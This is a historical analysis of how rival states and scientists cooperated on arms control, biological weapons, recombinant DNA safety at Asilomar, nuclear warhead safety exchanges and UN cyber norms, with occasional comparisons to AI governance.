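Two studies credit networks of experts with much of this. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), published in the same journal issue as Haas's article on epistemic communities, argues that a small American community of scientists and strategists worked out the ideas of arms control around 1960, gained posts and influence under Kennedy, and passed them on to Soviet counterparts. Adler's main evidence is the ABM Treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gives more weight to the Soviet side. Drawing on Soviet archives and interviews, he argues that scientists with foreign contacts and access to Soviet leaders helped persuade them to accept the partial test ban and limits on ABMs.

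The agreements can also be explained without the scientists' influence. The Cuban crisis frightened both leaders into the agreements of 1963. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so neither side could expect to win the arms race, and ABMs were expensive and unreliable. McNamara thought a full American system would cost about $40 billion. Soviet leaders may also have been influenced more by fear of American technology than by American theory. In August 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an ABM system, which gave them good reason to want limits before the Americans got ahead.

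Crisis, parity and cost explain fairly well when the two governments agreed, but they explain less about what was in the agreements. The governments limited defences tightly and offensive missiles only loosely. Parity might instead have led them to limit offensive missiles strictly and leave defences alone, which is closer to what Kosygin wanted in 1967. Their choice is hard to explain unless both had at least partly accepted the unusual idea that defences could be dangerous, which scientists had spent years putting to Soviet colleagues. Similarly, the long technical argument explains why the test ban left out underground tests, which the Cuban crisis does not explain.

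The experts therefore played a real but limited part. Kraft and Sachse's warning about Pugwash also applies here, since nobody can show that a particular conversation changed a Soviet decision. Haas's theory works best when experts agree, but Bethe and Edward Teller, the physicist who led the opposition to a test ban, gave the American government contradictory advice about whether a ban was safe.

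### The five questions

Every channel in this period opened after security rivalry had set the terms, but some of the subjects were newer than others. Underground testing was less than a year old when the Conference of Experts met, and scientists began discussing ABMs before either country had a working nationwide system. The experts' agreement was fragile because underground testing was new, whereas the newness of ABMs left the two governments with less to dismantle.

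The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement required almost no sacrifice, and both governments accepted them readily once accidents had shown the need. The partial test ban demanded more of the Soviet Union, because it had far less experience of testing underground. The ABM Treaty required both countries to give up hope of protecting most of their people.

Verification shaped the agreements more than any other factor. Governments banned activities they could monitor from outside the other country, but not those that would have required frequent on-site inspections. A dispute over inspectors had prevented a complete test ban, but the ABM negotiators avoided it because by 1972 satellites could count missile sites.

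Scientists did best when diplomats gave them a question with a technical answer, as at the Conference of Experts, or when they had years to persuade one another in private. They did worse when governments asked them how much risk of cheating was acceptable, which is a political judgement.

Later crises disrupted some of these channels. The U-2 affair ended the joint seismic research within weeks, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the missile talks by more than a year. The simpler channels lasted better. Washington and Moscow used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the Americans explained that Sixth Fleet aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. The two navies kept holding their reviews in the early 1980s, when most other military contact had stopped.

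## 1969 to 1979: The biological weapons ban and the Asilomar conference

The test-ban negotiators had banned only what they could monitor from abroad, whereas the diplomats working on biological weapons banned them completely and set up no way to check that anyone had stopped making them. Their treaty took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after molecular biologists, who had decided not to discuss weapons, met at Asilomar, California, to write safety rules for genetic engineering.

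### Why both superpowers could sign

The United States began its biological weapons programme in 1943 and eventually prepared seven germs and toxins for use in war. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the programme and promised to destroy the stocks, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His advisers doubted that the weapons were worth having. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American research might also show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was a friend of Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, and *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) credits that friendship with a significant role in the decision.

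Britain had proposed in 1968 that diplomats deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union dropped its objections in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons. The Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, and it gave members nine months to destroy what they had.

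The Biological Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose. Members may keep germs and toxins for vaccines, medicine or protection, but only in types and quantities that those uses justify. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, so an inspector would often have to judge what the owner intended. Research on defence is just as ambiguous. In 1968 Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote to Meselson that countries such as Britain and Sweden might sensibly do some work "of a more or less defensive nature". He also worried that somebody might one day invent a good biological weapon.

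The Soviet Union still opposed foreign inspectors, and American officials saw little need to insist on them for weapons the United States had already given up. An early British draft would have let the United Nations investigate reports that a country had used biological weapons, but the superpowers left this out. A treaty member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

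### What the Soviet Union did next

The Soviet government had a biological weapons programme when it signed the Convention. In July 1971, while diplomats were still drafting it, a field test on an island in the Aral Sea apparently caused a smallpox outbreak that infected ten people and killed three.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of research and production sites that looked civilian. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. A related project called FERMENT used genetic engineering to develop new weapons.

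Soviet biologists had their own reasons to take part. Stalin's government had been hostile to genetics, and the field had fallen far behind the West. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), molecular biologists agreed to develop weapons in exchange for large increases in funding. Distrust was another reason. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Without inspections, they could not confirm that it was true.

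### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the leak to workers removing a clogged exhaust filter and not replacing it. The machines ran for several hours without a filter, and the spores drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. The amount released may have been as little as a few milligrams.

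Soviet reports gave 96 cases of anthrax and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* counts 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths over 43 days. The KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so the exact toll is unknown.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was a believable explanation because people can catch anthrax from infected animals, though rarely by inhaling it. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons accident, and the CIA brought in Meselson to help assess the explanations, as he recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. After talking to Soviet officials and doctors in the 1980s, he found the meat story plausible.

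Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and thirteen years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged that the military had caused it, and Meselson was able to take a team there. They found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on 2 April 1979. Tissue that local pathologists had kept from the autopsies showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

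### Biologists pause their own research

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg eventually dropped that part of the work.

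Two years later, new enzymes had made DNA much easier to cut and join. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a June 1973 conference where scientists voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. Berg led the resulting committee. In July 1974 it published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. The committee could not enforce the pause, but a government research agency in France imposed a similar one through its review of grants.

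The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign institutions and 21 from the news media. According to the list in Fredrickson's appendix, the foreign scientists came from fifteen countries. Five were Soviet, led by Alexander Bayev of the Institute of Molecular Biology in Moscow. The organisers chose people for their expertise and did not ask governments to send representatives.

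The participants disagreed sharply over how dangerous the work was. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, worried that their recommendations would become law. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, won support for what he called biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts and regulators might treat an accident. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement, and the meeting approved it the next day with only four or five votes against.

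The final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matches precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment:

| Risk | Example | Laboratory precautions | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary strains |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, staff access only, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray | Safer strains as they become available |
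| Moderate | DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, more use of cabinets, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Strains tested to show that they grow only in the laboratory |

Scientists were to postpone some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The statement called for stricter protection at first, to be revised as scientists learned more.

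The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines in 1976. Laboratories had to follow them to keep their grants, and many private companies did so voluntarily. Britain and other countries wrote their own rules, and the European Molecular Biology Organization ran an advisory committee on recombinant DNA from 1975 to 1980. In 1978 Fredrickson, by then NIH director, took a draft revision of the American guidelines to Bayev in Moscow. Regulators began to relax the rules substantially at the end of that year, because the feared accidents had not happened.

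### Leaving weapons off the agenda

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of biological warfare, which he said the meeting was not designed to deal with. He nevertheless called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology" for it. One working group had just written that military uses were perhaps the greatest danger, and wanted an international treaty to forbid making genetically altered microbes for any military purpose. The organisers left this out of their draft. When participants asked why, Baltimore said the meeting was split, and that some people saw the issue as one of free inquiry. Berg offered a compromise, which became the statement that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

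There is a good case for the narrow agenda. In the time they had, the participants barely agreed about laboratory safety. They could apply their conclusions on safety in their own laboratories, but they had no authority over armies. Soviet scientists could also support safety rules without criticising their government. As the conference ended, Bayev said that the scientific community could stay united even in a politically divided world.

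But that community was already divided. Three of the Soviet participants hid their ties to their country's weapons work, according to South Seattle Emerald, and FERMENT had begun before the meeting. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, thinks the meeting was meant to support an existing plan for voluntary NIH controls, so it had to exclude the hardest questions about military and industrial uses. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists can govern themselves, which organisers of AI meetings later borrowed. If so, the omission of weapons was serious, because scientists cannot govern secret work that their colleagues do for a state.

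It is less clear what a debate on weapons would have achieved. The working group wanted a treaty, but governments had already negotiated one. Baltimore learned this only after the conference, when an American arms control official told him that the 1972 Convention covered new biological weapons. The Convention's members confirmed in 1980 that it applied to recombinant DNA. Its main weakness was the lack of inspections, and the working group had not proposed any. Meselson understood both bacterial genetics and the Convention, and might have raised the problem, but he was not at Asilomar. Leaving weapons off the agenda probably did not prevent a useful rule, but it meant the biologists missed a chance to discuss how anyone would detect a secret weapons programme.

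### Whether an unverified ban is worth having

The earlier formula for how much trust a government needs, (*S* − *L*)/(*D* − *L*), helps explain why the United States signed. It had already given up its biological weapons, so if the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would be little worse off than with no treaty. Suppose a ban that everyone obeys is worth 100 (*D*), no treaty is worth 60 (*S*) and being cheated is worth 58 (*L*). The United States then needs only about 5 per cent confidence that the Soviet Union will comply. But if signing makes the United States less watchful, so that it spends less on vaccines and intelligence, being cheated might be worth only 40, and the threshold rises to about 33 per cent. An unverified ban is therefore reasonable for a government that keeps looking for violations and would not want the weapons anyway.

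*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) defends the Convention on the ground that no state is documented to have attacked another with biological weapons in its fifty years. This is weak evidence, since such attacks were also rare before 1975, and the Soviet Union never used the large arsenal it built. A better argument is that the Convention is legally binding. After Pasechnik defected, the British and American governments could object to the Soviet programme as a broken promise, and in 1992 Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work.

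Negotiators also found it hard to add verification later. A group of experts began studying possible measures in 1991, and diplomats then drafted an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials said a cheater could still hide work at undeclared sites, and they wanted to protect companies' commercial secrets. There was no genetic engineering industry in 1972, so inspections would have threatened fewer businesses then. Waiting made control harder, as Collingridge described. But the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused inspections in 1972, and insisting on them would probably have prevented a treaty.

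The Asilomar rules were easy to change. Scientists began with strict precautions and loosened them as they learned more, which is a practical way to regulate a technology before anyone understands it. They could do this because each country enforced its own rules, and because a laboratory that ignored them mainly endangered its own staff and neighbours.

### The five questions

The Convention came late, almost thirty years after the American weapons programme began. Asilomar came much earlier in its technology's development, within about three years of the first recombinant DNA experiments. It is the closest case so far to open talks on a new technology before security rivalry set the terms, although the Soviet government had already made the subject a military secret. Rivals can start treating a technology as a security matter at different times, and the one still discussing it openly may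 not know that the other has changed.

The United States gave up a biological arsenal it no longer valued, and the Soviet Union gave up only what it chose to. The biologists lost time and had to pay for safer laboratories. A funding agency could check whether the biologists followed the rules, but members of the Convention had to rely on their own intelligence services to check each other's compliance.

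Governments negotiated the Convention with advice from scientists such as Meselson, while scientists ran Asilomar. Haas's theory assumes that experts from different countries can trust each other's accounts of the facts. But some Soviet experts at Asilomar concealed their work, and Soviet doctors and officials later misled one of the best-informed biologists in the West about Sverdlovsk.

The Convention's first serious crisis came in March 1980, when the United States asked the Soviet Union about Sverdlovsk while members were meeting in Geneva to review the treaty. Soviet diplomats repeated the story about meat and refused to say more. The conference still ended with an agreed declaration, and members have continued to review the treaty, usually every five years.

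## 1961 to 2007: Sharing nuclear safety methods with rivals

The agreements on nuclear testing, missile defences and germ weapons required governments to stop or limit weapons activities. A government can also make itself safer by helping its rival control weapons safely. From the early 1960s, American officials and scientists tried to do this by sharing methods for preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosions.

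One such method is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon by interrupting its arming or firing system until someone enters the right code. American officials wanted such locks after visitors touring NATO bases in 1960 found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a single American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was on the tour, helped get the locks developed. The first PALs were essentially combination locks. Engineers later built them deep into the weapon, where a thief could not easily bypass them, and encrypted some of the information needed to fire it.

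An environmental sensing device guards against accidents by keeping the weapon from arming until it detects the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch followed by free fall. A warhead that falls off a lorry or burns in a hangar does not go through that sequence.

### Why help a rival, and why not

A Soviet missile launched by a rogue officer would have done as much damage to an American city as one launched on Moscow's orders, and American leaders might have responded the same way. The United States therefore had a direct interest in the Soviet Union having good locks on its nuclear weapons.

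But a government that trusts its weapons more may take more risks with them, by spreading them among more units or keeping more of them ready to fire. This could cancel the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival keeps 100 weapons ready and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unauthorised use in a year, so the total risk is about 1 in 1,000. Locks that remove nine-tenths of the risk from each weapon would cut the total to about 1 in 10,000. If the locks led the rival to keep 1,000 weapons ready, the total would return to about 1 in 1,000.

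Sharing can also reveal weaknesses. An engineer who explains how a lock works gives the rival some idea of how to defeat it, and the rival may have to describe its own weapons to get useful advice. Politicians risk losing votes because opponents can easily portray help with nuclear safety as help with nuclear weapons.

### Ding's theory

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asked why the United States managed to share nuclear safety methods with some countries and not others. He argues that it depends on how complex the method is. A simple method can be shared just by describing the idea. Once Soviet engineers knew that a bomb could have a combination lock, they could design one themselves. A complex method depends on practical knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to build a lock into a particular warhead without making the warhead unreliable.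 Engineers pass on that knowledge only by working together repeatedly and trusting each other.

Ding compared four cases, using archives and 20 interviews. His two variables, the complexity of the method and the strength of earlier technical cooperation, give four combinations:

| | Little earlier cooperation | Strong earlier cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple method | Sharing can succeed: Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Sharing should be easy: none of the four cases |
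| Complex method | Sharing fails: China, 1990–99, and Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Sharing can succeed: Russia, 1994–2007 |

In the Soviet case, Americans described the new locks in a speech, in the press and at Pugwash meetings. John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, gave the speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet officials did not have to reply, or admit that their own weapons needed better locks. The Soviet Union later fitted coded locks, but it is hard to say how much the American hints contributed, because Soviet leaders kept unusually tight political control over their warheads and had their own reasons to want locks.

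### From seismometers to warheads

By the 1980s the locks were too complex to explain in a speech, and American and Soviet weapon designers had never worked together. Their later contacts grew out of a private project to monitor nuclear tests. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen on Niels Bohr's idea of an "open world", the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let foreigners put seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already campaigning for monitoring stations around both countries' test sites.

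On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three stations around each country's main test site. Researchers from three American universities had the first Soviet station in place on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The project was private on the American side, but that same day the Soviet Communist Party's leadership declared the government's support, put Velikhov in charge and told its propaganda department to publicise the work, according to the Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986).

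The American government was less welcoming. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) reports that officials would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method of measuring a bomb's yield. The Soviet side declined these conditions, so the NRDC had to choose the sites without the seismologists. The NRDC still credited the project with helping to persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests. Congress dropped the measure before it became law.

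The dispute over CORRTEX concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified it, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They were misreading the seismic signals because they did not allow enough for the difference between Soviet and Nevada rock, which had also misled the negotiators of 1960. Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian history of the seismic project, *Советско-американский проект*, credits the project and the correction of this mistake with restarting stalled talks.

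In 1987 the two governments sent weapons scientists to Geneva to help the diplomats agree on how to measure yields. They decided to try out their methods together. Both sides measured an explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk in September. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time that scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had been able to work together. The treaty came into force in 1990.

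CORRTEX required a cable in the ground near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which it shortened showed how large the explosion was. Soviet scientists worried that the cable would also pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, but they could hardly explain this without revealing what they wanted to hide. The Russian physicist Evgeny Avrorin recalls in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023) that the scientists filtered out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the yield measurement did not need. Avrorin thought the experiment taught both sides to work together on matters that bordered on secret subjects.

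The collapse of the Soviet Union gave them an urgent reason to do so. Russia had to bring home thousands of warheads from other former Soviet republics and dismantle many of them. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, reports that Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, asked in Washington in November 1991 for help with weapon safety. The heads of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and that December Russian specialists suggested at Los Alamos that the two sides cooperate on dismantling warheads.

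Washington was slow to respond, so the American laboratories started with less sensitive subjects. Roger Hagengruber, a vice-president of Sandia National Laboratories, set aside $1 million, and the State Department approved joint seminars. In July 1993 about 30 Russian specialists met six Americans in Ekaterinburg and greeted them with "Colleagues!" By the end of September the two sides had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total, on subjects such as containers that could survive an accident. Formal negotiations on a wider exchange took only three rounds in 1994. Paul White of Los Alamos attributed the speed to the trust the scientists had already built.

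The U.S. and Russian governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement on 16 December 1994. It covered the safe dismantling of warheads and their protection by "external means". The *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) allowed the exchange of only unclassified information and required the joint committee to make every decision by consensus. As written, it did not cover the locks and sensors inside a warhead. The Russian case is therefore a less demanding test of Ding's theory than it first appears, because the engineers did not have to show each other their most closely guarded designs.

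The exchange still had useful results. German Smirnov, who co-led a working group on storage and transport, remembered deliveries of railway cars, protective equipment and tools for emergency teams. Russian officials had also expected fast American computers, but the State and Commerce Departments refused to allow the transfer. Yuri Barmakov, who ran one of the Russian institutes, said that by the early 2000s his staff had become more interested in joint science than in American contracts, but by then the exchange was slowing down.

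### Chinese requests for help

China also asked for help with PALs. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Agnew brought back the request after visiting the Lop Nur test site in 1982 as a private citizen. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was doubtful because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and China, having tested a bomb before 1967, counted as a nuclear-weapon state. Its first test was in 1964.

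Ding counts nine visits to China by American scientists between 1990 and 1999, and reports that a Chinese request for locks went unanswered. In June 1990 five Americans visited Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories. Their hosts let them in knowing that three of the five worked with American intelligence analysts. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, went to China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994. He learned only later that its staff had carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week.

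Hecker's laboratory had concluded earlier that year that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe. The weapons seemed to lack one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. Hecker wanted to start with basic science and move on to warhead safety once the two sides trusted each other.

Officials in Washington feared spying and worried about China's links to Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and six government bodies supervised it. American and Chinese specialists held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they gave a demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding nuclear material. But the programme now included many civilian laboratories, and Los Alamos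 lost its close ties with Chinese weapon designers. American and Chinese specialists never had nearly as many projects as the 40 that Americans and Russians had started in a few months of 1993.

### The Cox report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to find out whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. Three years earlier a Chinese informant had given the CIA documents showing that China had details of the W-88, an advanced warhead for American submarine missiles. The committee concluded that China had stolen design secrets for the most advanced American nuclear weapons.

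The classified version was ready in January 1999. In March, the New York Times published an article on an alleged breach at Los Alamos. The government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. He later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with spying. The newspaper eventually said its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

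The fear of spying had some basis. In April 1999, a government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and had probably advanced faster as a result. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also wanted officials to assess contacts between the laboratories separately, because those contacts might be valuable for safety. Hecker helped build the contacts and ran Los Alamos during much of the period under suspicion, so he has a stake in defending them. The panel was more independent, and it did not recommend ending them.

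The exchanges ended anyway. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged contact with Chinese weapons scientists, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories. This closely follows the process that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde described. The inquiry had begun with satellites, but once the press and much of Congress had accepted the committee's warning, a tightly supervised exchange on guarding nuclear material became unacceptable too.

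The exchange was hard to restart. In 2003 Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to offer renewed cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, wanted the letter to state that the past exchange had been legal and beneficial to both sides. Brooks could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Chinese scientists told Hecker that the wording mattered because many people in China had also believed the Cox report, and even relatives of the country's bomb designers suspected the designers of relying on stolen American work.

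Civilian cooperation recovered better. American and Chinese specialists secured radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a joint training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing in 2016. Chinese weapons scientists also met American academics and continued the work with Russian weapons laboratories that they had begun in the early 1990s. However, NTI (2026) reported that by July 2026 strategic competition had derailed official US-Chinese cooperation on nuclear security, leaving the discussion to unofficial meetings.

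### Does the theory hold?

Ding's fourth case is Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials worried that terrorists might seize a Pakistani bomb. The United States provided equipment and training to protect Pakistan's nuclear sites but did not share PALs. Pakistani officers feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also a more serious obstacle here, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state.

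Four cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since each kind of success has only one example. The United States may have shared more with Russia simply because relations were warm after the Cold War. The Soviet and Pakistani cases are partial evidence against this explanation. Americans told the Soviet Union about PALs during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, while Pakistan did not get them even when it was an American partner after 2001. But the Soviet case involved a simple method, which needs little trust according to Ding's theory. Pakistan is therefore the main evidence against the explanation based on warm relations, and the law and the fear of sabotage could account for that failure without any theory about engineers.

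Warm relations and technical contact are also hard to separate in Russia's case, because the joint tests of 1988 followed the thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev. The events of 1993 give Ding more support, since the engineers were running joint projects before their governments agreed on an exchange. Money may also have mattered. Barmakov admitted that curiosity and "materialistic interest" had drawn his institute in, and China's laboratories were under no such financial strain.

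The Chinese case fits the theory less well. Chinese and American scientists had been visiting each other's laboratories since the late 1970s, and weapon designers on both sides wanted to do more, but officials and members of Congress prevented them. Sharing complex methods probably required contact between engineers, but it also required politicians willing to defend it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers the need for contact but not for political support when it cites PALs as a reason to build contacts between AI experts early.

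### The five questions

All these channels opened long after the security framing was firmly established. The seismic project began about four decades after Hiroshima, and the Russian exchange dealt with one of the most secret subjects either government had. They show that rivals can start talks late, but renewed security framing can close a channel that has already begun to work, as happened with the Cox report.

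The Americans lost almost nothing by sharing a simple idea. The later exchanges were more likely to expose secrets, so both governments excluded classified information. Neither side needed to verify much, because no one had promised to give up a weapon. American engineers could not confirm that Russia had installed every piece of equipment properly, but if it had not, the United States would have been about as safe as before.

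Scientists began most of this work, and governments then took it over. The physicist Yang Fujia, who arranged many of the Chinese visits, advised Hecker in 1994 to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing". But the two roles mixed almost at once on the American side, as government committees decided what the scientists could discuss.

The Russian exchange continued after the dispute over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. The Chinese exchange also survived an early crisis, when the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 delayed an American visit to Lop Nur by about a year.

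## 1998 to 2025: Talks on cyber operations

Cyber operations, in which people break into computer networks to spy, steal or cause damage, have much the same features as AI, so the talks on them are the closest earlier case to talks on AI. They are harder to separate from ordinary life than nuclear weapons, which have one use and are owned only by governments. A program that tests a company's defences can also help someone break into a power station. Private firms own most of the networks and write most of the software. No satellite can count a country's hacking tools, and the tools change quickly.

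### Russia's proposal of 1998

*Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative* (Lavrov, 1998) contains an appeal from Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, for the United Nations to take preventive measures at once, before "information weapons" led to a new arms race. He conceded that the danger was perhaps only potential, but thought the weapons' effects might be comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. His draft resolution asked governments for their views on how to define information weapons, whether to ban the most dangerous kinds, and whether to set up an international centre to monitor threats.

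Ivanov made almost the same case for acting early that people now make about AI, but he was not ahead of the military. The American armed forces published a doctrine for attacking and defending information systems that October, a few weeks after his letter.

By the end of that month, Russian diplomats had proposed a milder draft resolution. In it they asked about legal regimes to "secure" global information systems, according to the United Nations' *Texts Address, Among Others, Information Security, Security Assurances to Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (1998). The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States would not discuss a treaty.

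Maurer (2011), in a study of the UN's work on cyber security, describes several reasons for American distrust. The United States was the leader in the field and had the most to lose from limits. American officials later worried that Russia and China could use third parties to get round a treaty. American and European officials also suspected that Russia wanted international approval for censorship. The Canadian political scientist Ronald Deibert largely agreed that the proposal was insincere, but said he would still have used it as an opening to discuss mutual restraint. Richard Clarke, a former White House official, admitted in a 2010 book that he had rejected the proposal himself, and suggested that the United States might reconsider.

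The two governments also defined the subject differently. For the United States, cyber security meant protecting networks and data from intruders. Russia preferred the term "information security". *The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that the Russian definition also covers "information per se". Under that definition, a foreign website that helps protesters organise could count as a threat even if it damages no computer. Both governments treated the subject as a security matter, but the Russian government worried about its political control and the American government about its networks, so a ban on information weapons would have meant something different to each.

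### The expert groups

The UN usually appointed a Group of Governmental Experts, in which specialists chosen by 15 to 25 governments met in private and could issue a report only if they all agreed. The first group began work in 2004 and ended in 2005 without a report. The UN blamed the complexity of the issues. A Russian delegate quoted by Maurer said the members could not agree on whether existing international law was enough to deal with hostile uses of information technology.

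That October the United States cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution, and it kept voting against it until 2008. US opposition made Russia less isolated. In 2006 China and seven other countries co-sponsored the resolution, which Russia had until then sponsored alone.

In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic until they stopped working, and similar attacks accompanied Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. Relations improved after these attacks and after Barack Obama became president in 2009, wanting better ties with both Russia and the UN. A senior Russian delegation held talks in Washington that November. In 2010 a second expert group agreed on a report recommending more discussion of norms and measures to build confidence, and the United States co-sponsored the Russian resolution for the first time. By then the resolution no longer called on governments to define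 information weapons. Defining them could have been a first step towards a treaty.

In 2013 a third group, which again included the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to cyberspace. A group of 20 countries went further in 2015. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) sets out eleven voluntary norms, under which states should:

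1. cooperate to make the use of these technologies more stable and to prevent harmful practices
2. consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker
3. not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts
4. exchange information and help one another prosecute criminal and terrorist uses
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression
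6. not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law
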